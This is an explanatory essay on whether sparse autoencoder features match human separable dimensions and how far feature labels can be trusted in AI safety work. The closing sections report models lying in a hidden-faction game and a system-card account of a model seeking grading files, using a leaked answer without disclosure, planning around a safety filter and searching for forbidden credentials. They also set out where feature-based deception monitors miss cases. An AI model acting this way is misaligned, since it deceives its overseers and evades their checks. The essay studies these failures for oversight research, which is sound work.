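Suppose a block for colour has two coordinates, which define a point. The block's strength is the point's Euclidean distance from the origin, and the point's position indicates which colour it is. Rotating the axes leaves the strength unchanged, whereas it could change the L1 penalty in an ordinary SAE. One version of the method penalises the sum of the blocks' strengths. It therefore uses Euclidean distance within a block, which psychologists associate with integral dimensions, and city-block addition between blocks,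 which they associate with separable dimensions. However, Fel and colleagues built these rules into the method, so the rules are not evidence about how networks represent anything.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, three versions of the method recovered an average of 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, while the SAE recovered about 53 percent. In DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the shortest description of the activations. Part of this advantage comes from having fewer active units to specify. Choosing 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits, while choosing 32 active features out of 32,768 takes about 362.

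Fel and colleagues also revisited the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. A single block was active at every angle and represented the angle by its position. They searched DINOv3 for blocks that respond to lighting, using twelve computer-generated objects with the sun in different positions. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, another followed the amount of shadow, and both were active for all twelve objects.

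*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) found feature splitting in blocks too, and proposed a different rule for selecting blocks that reduces it. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit images better than language and video, because concepts in language and video may be hierarchical or change over time.

### Comparing concept manifolds with integral dimensions

Colour offers the best support for the parallel. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hue forms a closed loop in models that process images. So models do seem to store together some dimensions that people have trouble separating. But hue and lightness are still recognisable on Llama's colour surface,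 so its axes don't look arbitrary. Llama also learned about colour from text, including the numerical colour codes in web pages, so this arrangement may not have the same cause as human perception.

The blocks for lighting fit the other half of the prediction, since the model represents lighting the same way for a teapot and a cow. Llama's representation of years may fit as well. Some SAE features respond to the last digit of a year, so they activate for every tenth year, and others carry information about the decade. People can presumably attend to either digit by itself, although nobody seems to have run Garner's tests on years.

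The days of the week fit the idea of integrality less well, because they form one cyclic dimension and integrality is a relation between two. The plane containing the circle has two coordinates, but they are the sine and cosine of one angle, and people don't think of a day as having two such properties. Character count is also a single property, though it occupies six dimensions. Temperature is a single property too, and SAEs still tile it, dividing it into overlapping ranges. Tiling is therefore not a sign that people would find two dimensions integral.

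Blocks can also combine dimensions that people separate. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, introduce the idea with a tree, which can vary in size, leaf colour and species. Size and colour are a standard separable pair. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block for hats changes the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the direction the hat faces. Fel and colleagues laid a grid over this block, and the grid's axes had no clear meaning. People could probably judge the shape of a hat's crown while ignoring which way it faces, even though the grid's axes look like the arbitrary axes of an integral space. These properties belong to the same object, but that isn't enough to make them integral.

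The statistical test that Engels and colleagues used doesn't measure integrality either, since integral dimensions can vary independently. A better test would start with pairs of dimensions whose interference in people is already known. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), people judged one visual property while another varied. Colour hardly affected judgements of length, but luminance strongly affected judgements of saturation, and the reverse effect was much weaker. If SAE features match the dimensions people can separate, features for length should respond the same way whatever the colour, and features for saturation should change with luminance more than features for luminance change with saturation. No published study appears to have tested this by training the same SAE on both pairs. Even a feature that responded only to saturation wouldn't settle the question, because pitch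 and loudness are integral for people and still seem to have privileged axes.

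## Tests against known concepts and human judgements

Existing experiments cover only parts of the comparison between SAE features and human dimensions. Some test features on inputs whose factors the researchers controlled, and others compare networks with people's judgements of typicality and similarity.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with a known value for each of four concepts.

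| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training SAEs and 1,007 for testing them, and ran the sentences through Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They could vary the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training set from none to perfect. The test set had no such correlation, so a "science" feature that also partly tracked positive sentiment would respond to some test sentences that were not about science.

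They first trained linear probes on the models' original activations. Each probe identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the other three. Linear probes can therefore separate the four concepts in both models, so an SAE that merged the concepts would lose a distinction the model had.

They then trained several kinds of SAE, including top-k, ReLU and SpaDE, as well as sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences. For each concept value, such as "past", they found the feature whose activation correlated with it best. These correlations were well below those of the probes. Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training set barely affected probes and SpaDE until it passed 0.5, and it didn't affect shift autoencoders even when it was perfect. Public SAEs trained on ordinary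 text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so the narrow training set doesn't explain the gap between SAEs and probes.

### One concept per feature, ten features per concept

A feature might correlate poorly with a concept because it responds to other concepts too, or because it covers only part of the concept. Mueller and colleagues distinguished these cases with two scores from research on disentangled representations. They trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features and recorded how much each feature contributed. If pⱼ is the share of a feature's importance that belongs to concept j, and there are n concepts, then

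disentanglement = 1 + Σ pⱼ logₙ pⱼ

With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it matters only for tense, 0.5 if it matters equally for tense and voice, and 0 if it matters equally for all four.

Completeness applies the same formula to one concept and all m features. If qᵢ is feature i's share of the concept's importance, then

completeness = 1 + Σ qᵢ logₘ qᵢ

This score is 1 if a concept depends on a single feature and 0 if it depends equally on every feature. In a large dictionary, the score falls slowly as the concept depends on more features. With 10,000 features, a concept that depended equally on ten of them would score 0.75, and one that depended equally on 100 would score 0.5.

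Disentanglement was high for every kind of SAE, meaning that most features tracked one concept. Completeness was fairly low, because each concept depended on many features. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many features a probe could use, its performance levelled off at about ten features for most kinds of SAE. With ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50, but these SAEs were barely sparse, with 40 to 50 percent of their features active on a typical input.

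High disentanglement is good evidence against merging in this setting. A feature for "positive science sentence" would help predict both sentiment and domain, so it would score about 0.5. But the score is a weaker test than perceptual separability. A "past" feature could be twice as strong in passive sentences as in active ones and still score close to 1, because the classifier for voice would rely on better features and give this one almost no weight.

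Low completeness is a form of feature splitting. It needn't conflict with how people separate dimensions, since ten features for tense could all be unaffected by voice. But a researcher who labels one of them "past tense" will have captured only part of the concept.

### Steering one feature changes several concepts

To find out what the features do, Mueller and colleagues took the best feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in every concept. Selectivity compares the intended change with the unintended ones:

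selectivity = size of the intended change / total size of the changes to other concepts

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is only as large as all the unintended effects added together.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia 70M, mean (highest) | Gemma 2 2B, mean (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
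| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

These numbers understate how selective the features were, because the denominator adds up many unintended changes. For a sentiment feature, it covers two voices, two tenses and four domains. A selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the intended change was twice as large as the average unintended one, and 0.84 would mean it was almost seven times as large. The denominator can also count the same side effect twice, since a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present. The features mostly had their largest effect on the intended concept, but they didn't control it independently of the others.

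Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a higher correlation lowered the selectivity of top-k SAEs in Pythia but raised it in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues may instead have steered the wrong features, because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output. The changes became larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

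One example shows what a side effect can look like in text. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time," with a story about buying a box of pencils. When Mueller and colleagues steered a "science" feature, the story was about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. When they used an SAE trained on sentences where science and positive sentiment were perfectly correlated, the girl in the story had a heart condition and was also "brave".

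The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This rules out interactions between features as the cause of the side effects, but it is poor evidence of separability. Steering a feature adds a vector to the layer's activation, so the changes from steering two features must add up at that layer, whatever the features represent. The result therefore mainly shows that later layers respond to these changes almost linearly.

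Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, and that they tested only four concepts, all categorical. A continuous dimension such as brightness might give different results. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also produces activations the model would never normally have, so weaker steering might have smaller side effects.

The study also didn't test people. English speakers can name tense and voice separately, but English often marks both with the same word. In "the question was answered", "was" marks the past tense and helps form the passive. People might therefore have trouble ignoring voice when they judge tense.

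### Typical birds and yellow shovels

Other researchers have compared features with human judgements directly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how typical items are of a category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) used such ratings and found that language models group words into roughly the same categories as people do, but hardly reflect which members people consider typical.

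Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak repeated the comparison with SAE features in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put each word into a sentence such as "This is a robin." and recorded which features were active on the word. They then measured how much two words had in common:

overlap = features active on both words / features active on either word

If "robin" activated 60 features and "bird" activated 50, with 30 in common, the overlap would be 30/80, or 0.375. For each category, the researchers ranked the members by their overlap with the category's name and compared this ranking with people's ratings. The correlations were scattered around zero in models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

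The models' original activations did little better, so the SAEs probably hadn't discarded a clear human ranking. The overlap measure also ignores how strongly each feature is active. If a "bird" feature were twice as strong on "robin" as on "penguin", the measure would count it equally for both words, although such differences are an obvious place to look for typicality.

They also grouped the words into clusters and compared the clusters with human categories. The scores below are from each model's best layer. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

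| Model | Original activations | SAE features, best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |

SAE features did better only in the three largest Gemma models, and only slightly. If features matched the properties people use to sort things into categories, they should have made those categories easier to find.

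Typicality has little to do with separability, because a penguin differs from a typical bird in many ways at once, but a second experiment in the same study is more relevant. If a model's features represent an object and its colour separately, "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the features active on the noun alone switched off. The losses grew with more adjectives and were often larger in later layers. Sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the expected features on artificial activations made from independent factors.

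Feature absorption could explain some of the losses. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses. But their Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma 3 and none of their other SAEs were, so differences between the models could have hidden an effect. In top-k SAEs, some losses are unavoidable, because a new feature can become active only if another switches off.

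Some of the features may also have switched off correctly. A feature for nouns that come directly after "a" should be inactive on "shovel" in "a yellow shovel". The experiment counted every feature on the noun, including those unrelated to shovels, so it probably overstates how much a colour changes the features for an object. Repeating it with only the features labelled as objects would be a much better test.

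### Dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can extract dimensions from people's judgements instead of starting with concepts they have chosen themselves. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. Its method gives each object a weight on every dimension and adjusts the weights to predict people's choices. It allows no negative weights and favours zeros. This produced 68 dimensions, for properties such as being related to food.

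They then treated the image classifier VGG-16 as another participant. For each of 20 million sets of three images, they found the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. These choices gave 70 dimensions. People are an imperfect standard for comparison because they agree with one another on only 67 percent of such choices, where guessing would give 33 percent, according to *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

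The best-matched human and network dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the rest matched less well. Even closely matched dimensions could differ in ways that were easy to miss. Both sets included a dimension related to animals, with similar images as the most representative examples, but the network's dimension was very weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. Heatmaps and computer-generated images had seemed to confirm the labels of the network's dimensions, and only the comparison with people revealed the difference. Human dimensions were mostly about what objects are, while more of the network's were about how objects look or a mixture of the two.

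Newer models may be closer to people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that extracted 66 dimensions each from the choices of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, and found strong agreement. But the models' dimensions came from their answers, so the study doesn't show whether any internal feature matches those dimensions.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, introduced a method that can be used on people, brain recordings and networks alike. It starts from a table S of similarities between items and looks for a table W of non-negative weights such that

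S ≈ WWᵀ

The similarity of two items is then the sum of the products of their weights on each dimension. Suppose people judge the similarity of the coloured shapes simply by counting shared properties.

| | Red triangle | Red square | Blue triangle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

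Apart from duplicates, the only non-negative dimensions that reproduce this table exactly are "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square". A dimension for red triangles alone couldn't account for the similarity between a red triangle and a red square. An SAE can represent that similarity even with separate "red triangle" and "red square" features, because the two features can point in similar directions.

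Real similarity judgements are less tidy, and the number of dimensions matters as much as it does for SAEs. Mahner, Lam and colleagues warn that too few dimensions can merge distinct factors and too many can split a single one. They choose the number by hiding some similarities and testing how well models with different numbers of dimensions predict them. In a simulation with four independent factors, their method detected the factors at higher noise levels than a standard comparison of whole similarity tables, though they set it to the correct number of dimensions. When they applied the method to the vision-language model CLIP, they found dimensions for colour and for whether something is animate.

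However, dimensions extracted from similarity judgements are not necessarily separable. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions from human judgements, including "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat" and "tools or elongated". People can presumably judge whether something is brown without considering what it is made of. But wooden objects are usually brown, so people's choices among photographs of ordinary objects can't always show which property they were using.

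Agreement between these dimensions and SAE features would also be hard to interpret. Both methods favour descriptions with few active units and no negative values, and that alone could make their results similar even if people and models represent the objects differently.

### Naming a feature and testing a dimension

Most human studies of SAE features test whether the features make sense to people. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 377 people to features from six vision models. Participants saw the images that activated a feature most, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

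People located the features much better than chance, with typical scores between 71 and 86, where chance is 50. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether their descriptions were plausible or agreed with other people's. They were most confident about features from the model DINOv2, but they located those features least accurately and agreed least in describing them.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants could apparently work out what the unit did not respond to and choose the other image.

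Other studies measure how alike the images that most activate a feature are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people compared the top images of two units, and their judgements agreed with an automatic score between 56 and 94 percent of the time, depending on how far apart the two units' scores were. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used the average similarity of a unit's five top images as an index of interpretability.

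People can separate colour from shape, yet a feature that combines them, such as "red triangle", would do very well on all of these tests. Everyone would give it the same name and could point to the red triangle in a new picture. Its top images would share both colour and shape, while those of a "red" feature would share only colour, so an index based on similarity could rate the combined feature higher.

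Someone looking at a feature's top images might correctly call it "bright colours" but still have trouble judging brightness while saturation varies, because the two are integral dimensions. People also have names for combinations of dimensions that they can attend to separately. Agreement on a name therefore shows that a feature matches a familiar category, but a test of separability has to vary another dimension and measure whether people can ignore it.

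### The same stimuli for people and a model

For a direct comparison, experimenters would give the same stimuli to people in Garner's sorting task and to a model with an SAE. For each pair of dimensions, the stimuli would include every combination of at least three levels of each, such as nine coloured shapes or nine patches of colour that vary in brightness and saturation. The experimenters should adjust the levels so that people judge each dimension about equally fast on its own. Otherwise, one dimension might interfere more just because its differences are easier to see.

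People would sort the stimuli by one dimension, first with the other fixed and then with it varying. Soto, Zheng and colleagues describe software that compares both accuracy and speed between these conditions, which matters because people might keep up their speed by making more mistakes. They note that this task can't show whether a failure of separability comes from perception or decision, so the same people should also do the identification task from general recognition theory.

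Researchers should use an SAE trained on ordinary images, because one trained on the balanced stimuli might learn features it would not otherwise have. They would use some of the stimuli to choose features for each dimension, and the rest for the activation, readout and intervention tests described earlier. They should consider groups of features as well as single ones. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, the clearest separation between colour and motion needed about 15 dimensions for each.

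One simple measure would divide how much a feature's activation changes with the irrelevant dimension by how much it changes with the relevant one. Suppose that varying shape slows people's judgements of colour by 5 milliseconds, while varying saturation slows their judgements of brightness by 60 milliseconds. The model's results could fall into four patterns.

| Colour features change with shape | Brightness features change with saturation | Interpretation |
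|---|---|---|
| Little | A lot | Features match what people can separate |
| Little | Little | Features recover the factors, including ones people find hard to separate |
| A lot | A lot | Features combine factors whether or not people can separate them |
| A lot | Little | Features show the reverse of the human pattern |

Two pairs of dimensions would be too few to establish a match. With a dozen pairs, researchers could check whether the pairs that interfere most in people are also the pairs that SAE features mix most. The correlation between interference and mixing would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

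Researchers should also repeat the measurements on the model's original activations and on SAEs with different widths and L0 values. If the activations already show the human pattern, the SAE has preserved it rather than created it. If the pattern appears at only one L0 value, the match may be an artifact of the sparsity constraint.

A text version could use the sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated. People would sort them by tense, with voice either fixed or varied, and then by voice, with tense either fixed or varied. If varying either one interfered with sorting by the other, a "past" feature that also affected voice would match human perception better than one that affected only tense.

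## What a feature's label can be trusted for in safety work

Suppose an SAE trained on a language model has a feature labelled "deception". The label is only a language model's summary of some passages on which the feature was active. A developer who takes the feature being inactive as a sign that an answer is honest, or who turns the feature down to make the model more honest, is assuming more than that summary shows.

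| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on deception in the examples behind the label | The examples share something else, or fall into several groups |
| It is active whenever there is deception | Absorption, splitting, or a kind of deception the examples left out |
| It is active only when there is deception | The feature has other meanings, or responds to text about deception |
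| Its activation doesn't vary with unrelated factors | The feature combines deception with something else, such as politics |
| Changing it changes deception and nothing else | The feature detects deception without controlling it, or has side effects |

A feature can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. Suppose a feature is active on every lie and on no honest statements, but its activation averages 4 on lies about politics and 2 on other lies. An alarm that goes off above 3 would catch mostly political lies.

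### Counting the missed cases

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and flags every output on which the feature is active. The feature is active on 60 percent of the deceptive outputs (a recall of 0.6), and 95 percent of the flagged outputs are deceptive (a precision of 0.95).

caught: 0.6 × 1,000 = 600

missed: 1,000 − 600 = 400

flagged: 600 / 0.95 ≈ 632

false alarms: 632 − 600 = 32

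Someone who read the flagged outputs would find that 19 out of 20 were deceptive and conclude that the label was right. They would conclude the same if recall were only 0.06, with 60 deceptive outputs caught and 940 missed. Overall accuracy is also a poor check, because it is 99.6 percent in the original case and would be 99 percent for a detector that never flagged anything.

A label written from passages that activate a feature, whether strongly or weakly, can't reveal the 400 missed cases, because the feature is inactive on all of them. Tests that score a label do use some inactive passages, but randomly chosen ones will seldom include a missed case. Only about 0.4 percent of the unflagged outputs are deceptive, so a random sample of 50 has an 18 percent chance of containing one or more. The developer would have to read about 740 unflagged outputs to have a 95 percent chance of finding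 one.

Measuring recall takes much less work if we start with outputs already known to be deceptive. With 100 of these, a feature whose true recall is 0.6 would usually give an estimate between 50 and 70 percent. But the misses may not be random. The "starts with S" feature described earlier consistently missed "short", and a deception feature could catch most false claims about history while missing every false claim a model makes about its own instructions. Average recall would not reveal this unless the known cases included both kinds.

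Precision also depends on how common deception is. If only 100 of the 100,000 outputs were deceptive, a feature with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 60 of them and still flag about 32 honest outputs. Its precision would fall from 95 to 65 percent.

Combining many features can raise recall, but pushing recall very high can produce many false alarms. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a classifier built on 1,598 features with deception-related descriptions caught most lies with very few false alarms, but catching over 99 percent of them meant flagging more than 10 percent of honest answers. For 99,000 honest answers, that would be more than 9,900 false alarms.

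### Several meanings under one label

Most labelling methods give each feature a single description, which can hide other things the feature responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each feature several descriptions. For each feature, it samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of activations, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model describe each group from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most. If the five descriptions are similar, the feature probably has one meaning.

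An earlier project called one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words such as "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

PRISM tested its descriptions by having a language model write texts that fit them, then comparing the neurons' activations on those texts and on ordinary ones. A score of 1 means that every matching text activated the neuron more than every ordinary text, and 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, but all five together averaged only 0.65. When the descriptions were taken from other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65 and all five together averaged 0.52. Picking the best of five thus inflates the score considerably, and many of the extra descriptions are weak. PRISM also samples only strong activations, so it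 can uncover additional meanings but not cases the neuron misses.

A label can be ambiguous even when the feature has one meaning. "Deception" might refer to text about deception, such as a report of a fraud trial, or to the act of deceiving someone. A model writing a novel in which a character lies is producing text about deception, but it isn't deceiving anyone. If a model falsely tells a user "I ran the tests", it is deceiving someone without mentioning deception. Labels come mostly from ordinary text, which has plenty of material about deception, while developers need to detect when the model itself is deceiving someone.

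### Features labelled "deception" during lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with such labels respond when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model played the hidden leader of one faction. The other players asked which side it was on, and it would probably lose if it answered truthfully. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

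They then examined Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". These were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. With Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried steering more than 100 features related to deception. The model went on lying about its faction whether they turned these features up or down. With the same tool, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas.

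This is good evidence against trusting the labels, but weaker evidence that the SAEs have no usable features for lying. Nobody would expect a feature for misinformation in the news to respond to a lie in a party game, and some of the other features may also have been about deception as a topic rather than the act of lying. The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

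Their other experiment chose features without using their labels. They gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features that differed most between responses where it made the trade and responses where it refused. The two groups of responses separated clearly when plotted. But these features had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions", which are about finance rather than dishonesty. The wording of the prompts also varied, so the features may have reflected differences in the prompts rather than in the model's decisions.

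*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also selects features by comparison, picking the two in each layer whose activations differ most between a model told to answer truthfully and the same model told to answer deceptively. In some layers, these features were strongly active under one instruction and almost inactive under the other, a much clearer separation than the labels gave in the game. However, a feature that represents the instruction to lie would show the same pattern, and it might not activate when a model lies without being told to.

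### Supervised probes

A developer who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe on examples of it, and each example the probe misses during training increases its loss. An SAE feature gets its label only after training, so training doesn't penalize the feature for missing cases of the concept that the label names.

*Position* summarizes two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers trained on the model's original activations, even when examples were few, unevenly divided between the classes or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. The SAE detected them less well than four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the text contained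 the concept.

One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activations it was computed from, and usually contains less. Features could still make that information easier to use, but they didn't in these comparisons.

The results for deception are similar. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes trained on SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B scored about the same as probes on the original activations, or slightly worse, on most sets of lies. The main exception was a set in which safety concerns overlapped with deception, where SAE features improved some scores. So the SAE seems to have kept the information about deception, but not in a form that made lies easier to detect.

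These classifiers could combine many features, while a developer relying on one label has only one feature to use. The tests on generated sentences showed that information about a single concept is often spread over about ten features. Probes have a related weakness, since a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss others. But their training examples are on record, so a developer can check which kinds of lie they include.

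### Features that detect and features that steer

Wu and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than steering with SAE features at making a model's answers include a given concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that much of SAE steering's poorer results came from steering the wrong features.

A feature's input and output scores both depend on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most when applied directly to the model's output layer. The input score is high if the tokens that activate the feature most are among these 20. The output score is high if amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," makes one of the 20 much more likely.

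In Gemma 2, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, and features in late layers high output scores. One feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model just repeated "school". Another feature, which promotes the word "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A developer who chose features by what activates them would tend to pick ones like the "primary" feature.

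Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test with Gemma 2 9B. The score below combines how well the text includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
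| ReFT-r1, trained on examples of each concept | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The filtered features scored about three times as high as the published result and came close to a method that needs training examples. At layer 31, however, Arad and colleagues got most of that improvement when they repeated the test without filtering. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature removes its concept from the test. The filtered score therefore covers only the concepts that had a suitable feature, while the other methods were scored on all of them.

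This method is harder to apply to deception. An output score measures whether a feature makes particular words more likely, which works for a feature about hair. Lies have no distinctive vocabulary, so a developer would have to measure whether the model's statements became more or less true.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering results. Features whose directions resembled a supervised probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests expanding the selection to include features that have split off from the same concept. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the similarity between a feature's direction and its neighbours' partly predicts how hard the feature is to steer. Measuring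 this similarity doesn't require running the model, so it could be a quick first screen. But the correlations were moderate at best, and the prediction got worse in deep layers.

### Effects that depend on the context

A feature that steers well in one context may do something else in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. If the feature worked like a simple control, these changes would point in roughly the same direction.

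The tests used three kinds of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the features help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 had a consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions. The other features tested were active when the model had to follow a pattern in the prompt, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. Only 3 of these 239 had a consistent direction.

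The features did affect the model's answers. In one task, the prompt taught the model which words went with which answers. Removing nine features from a top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine equally active features chosen at random left it at about 94 percent on average.

Some features should have different effects in different prompts. One that helps with copying, for example, should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues also couldn't classify the effects of more than half of the country features, and they tested only one layer of one small model. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a "deception" feature tested in a party game will have the same effect when the model writes a financial report. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity scores showed that side effects are common even within one context.

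### How developers use features

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025), the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on interpretability. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes SAE features as one of several experimental tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

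OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Its researchers compared the model's features before and after the training and found some "misaligned persona" features that control the effect. The comparison suggested which features to examine, and the researchers then changed those features to test whether they affected the misbehavior, which a label alone could not show.

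The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used features to monitor transcripts from the model's training for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system wrote pairs of texts that differed in whether they contained the concept, and Anthropic looked for features that distinguished them instead of relying on labels.

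The monitor flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. This threshold would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts that resembled the reference set, and many would be false alarms. Another system therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most concerning ones.

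A "strategic manipulation" feature was active when the model searched for files showing how its work would be graded. In another case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain records, but a search it ran accidentally returned the answer. No concerning features were active during the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and the model then used the answer without disclosing that it had done so.

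Anthropic compared the features with a second tool, which describes activations in ordinary language but can produce made-up details. In one case, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the descriptions suggested that the model treated its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it considered this wrong, although a label such as "policy violation" can easily suggest both.

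In a transcript where the model had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, though the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

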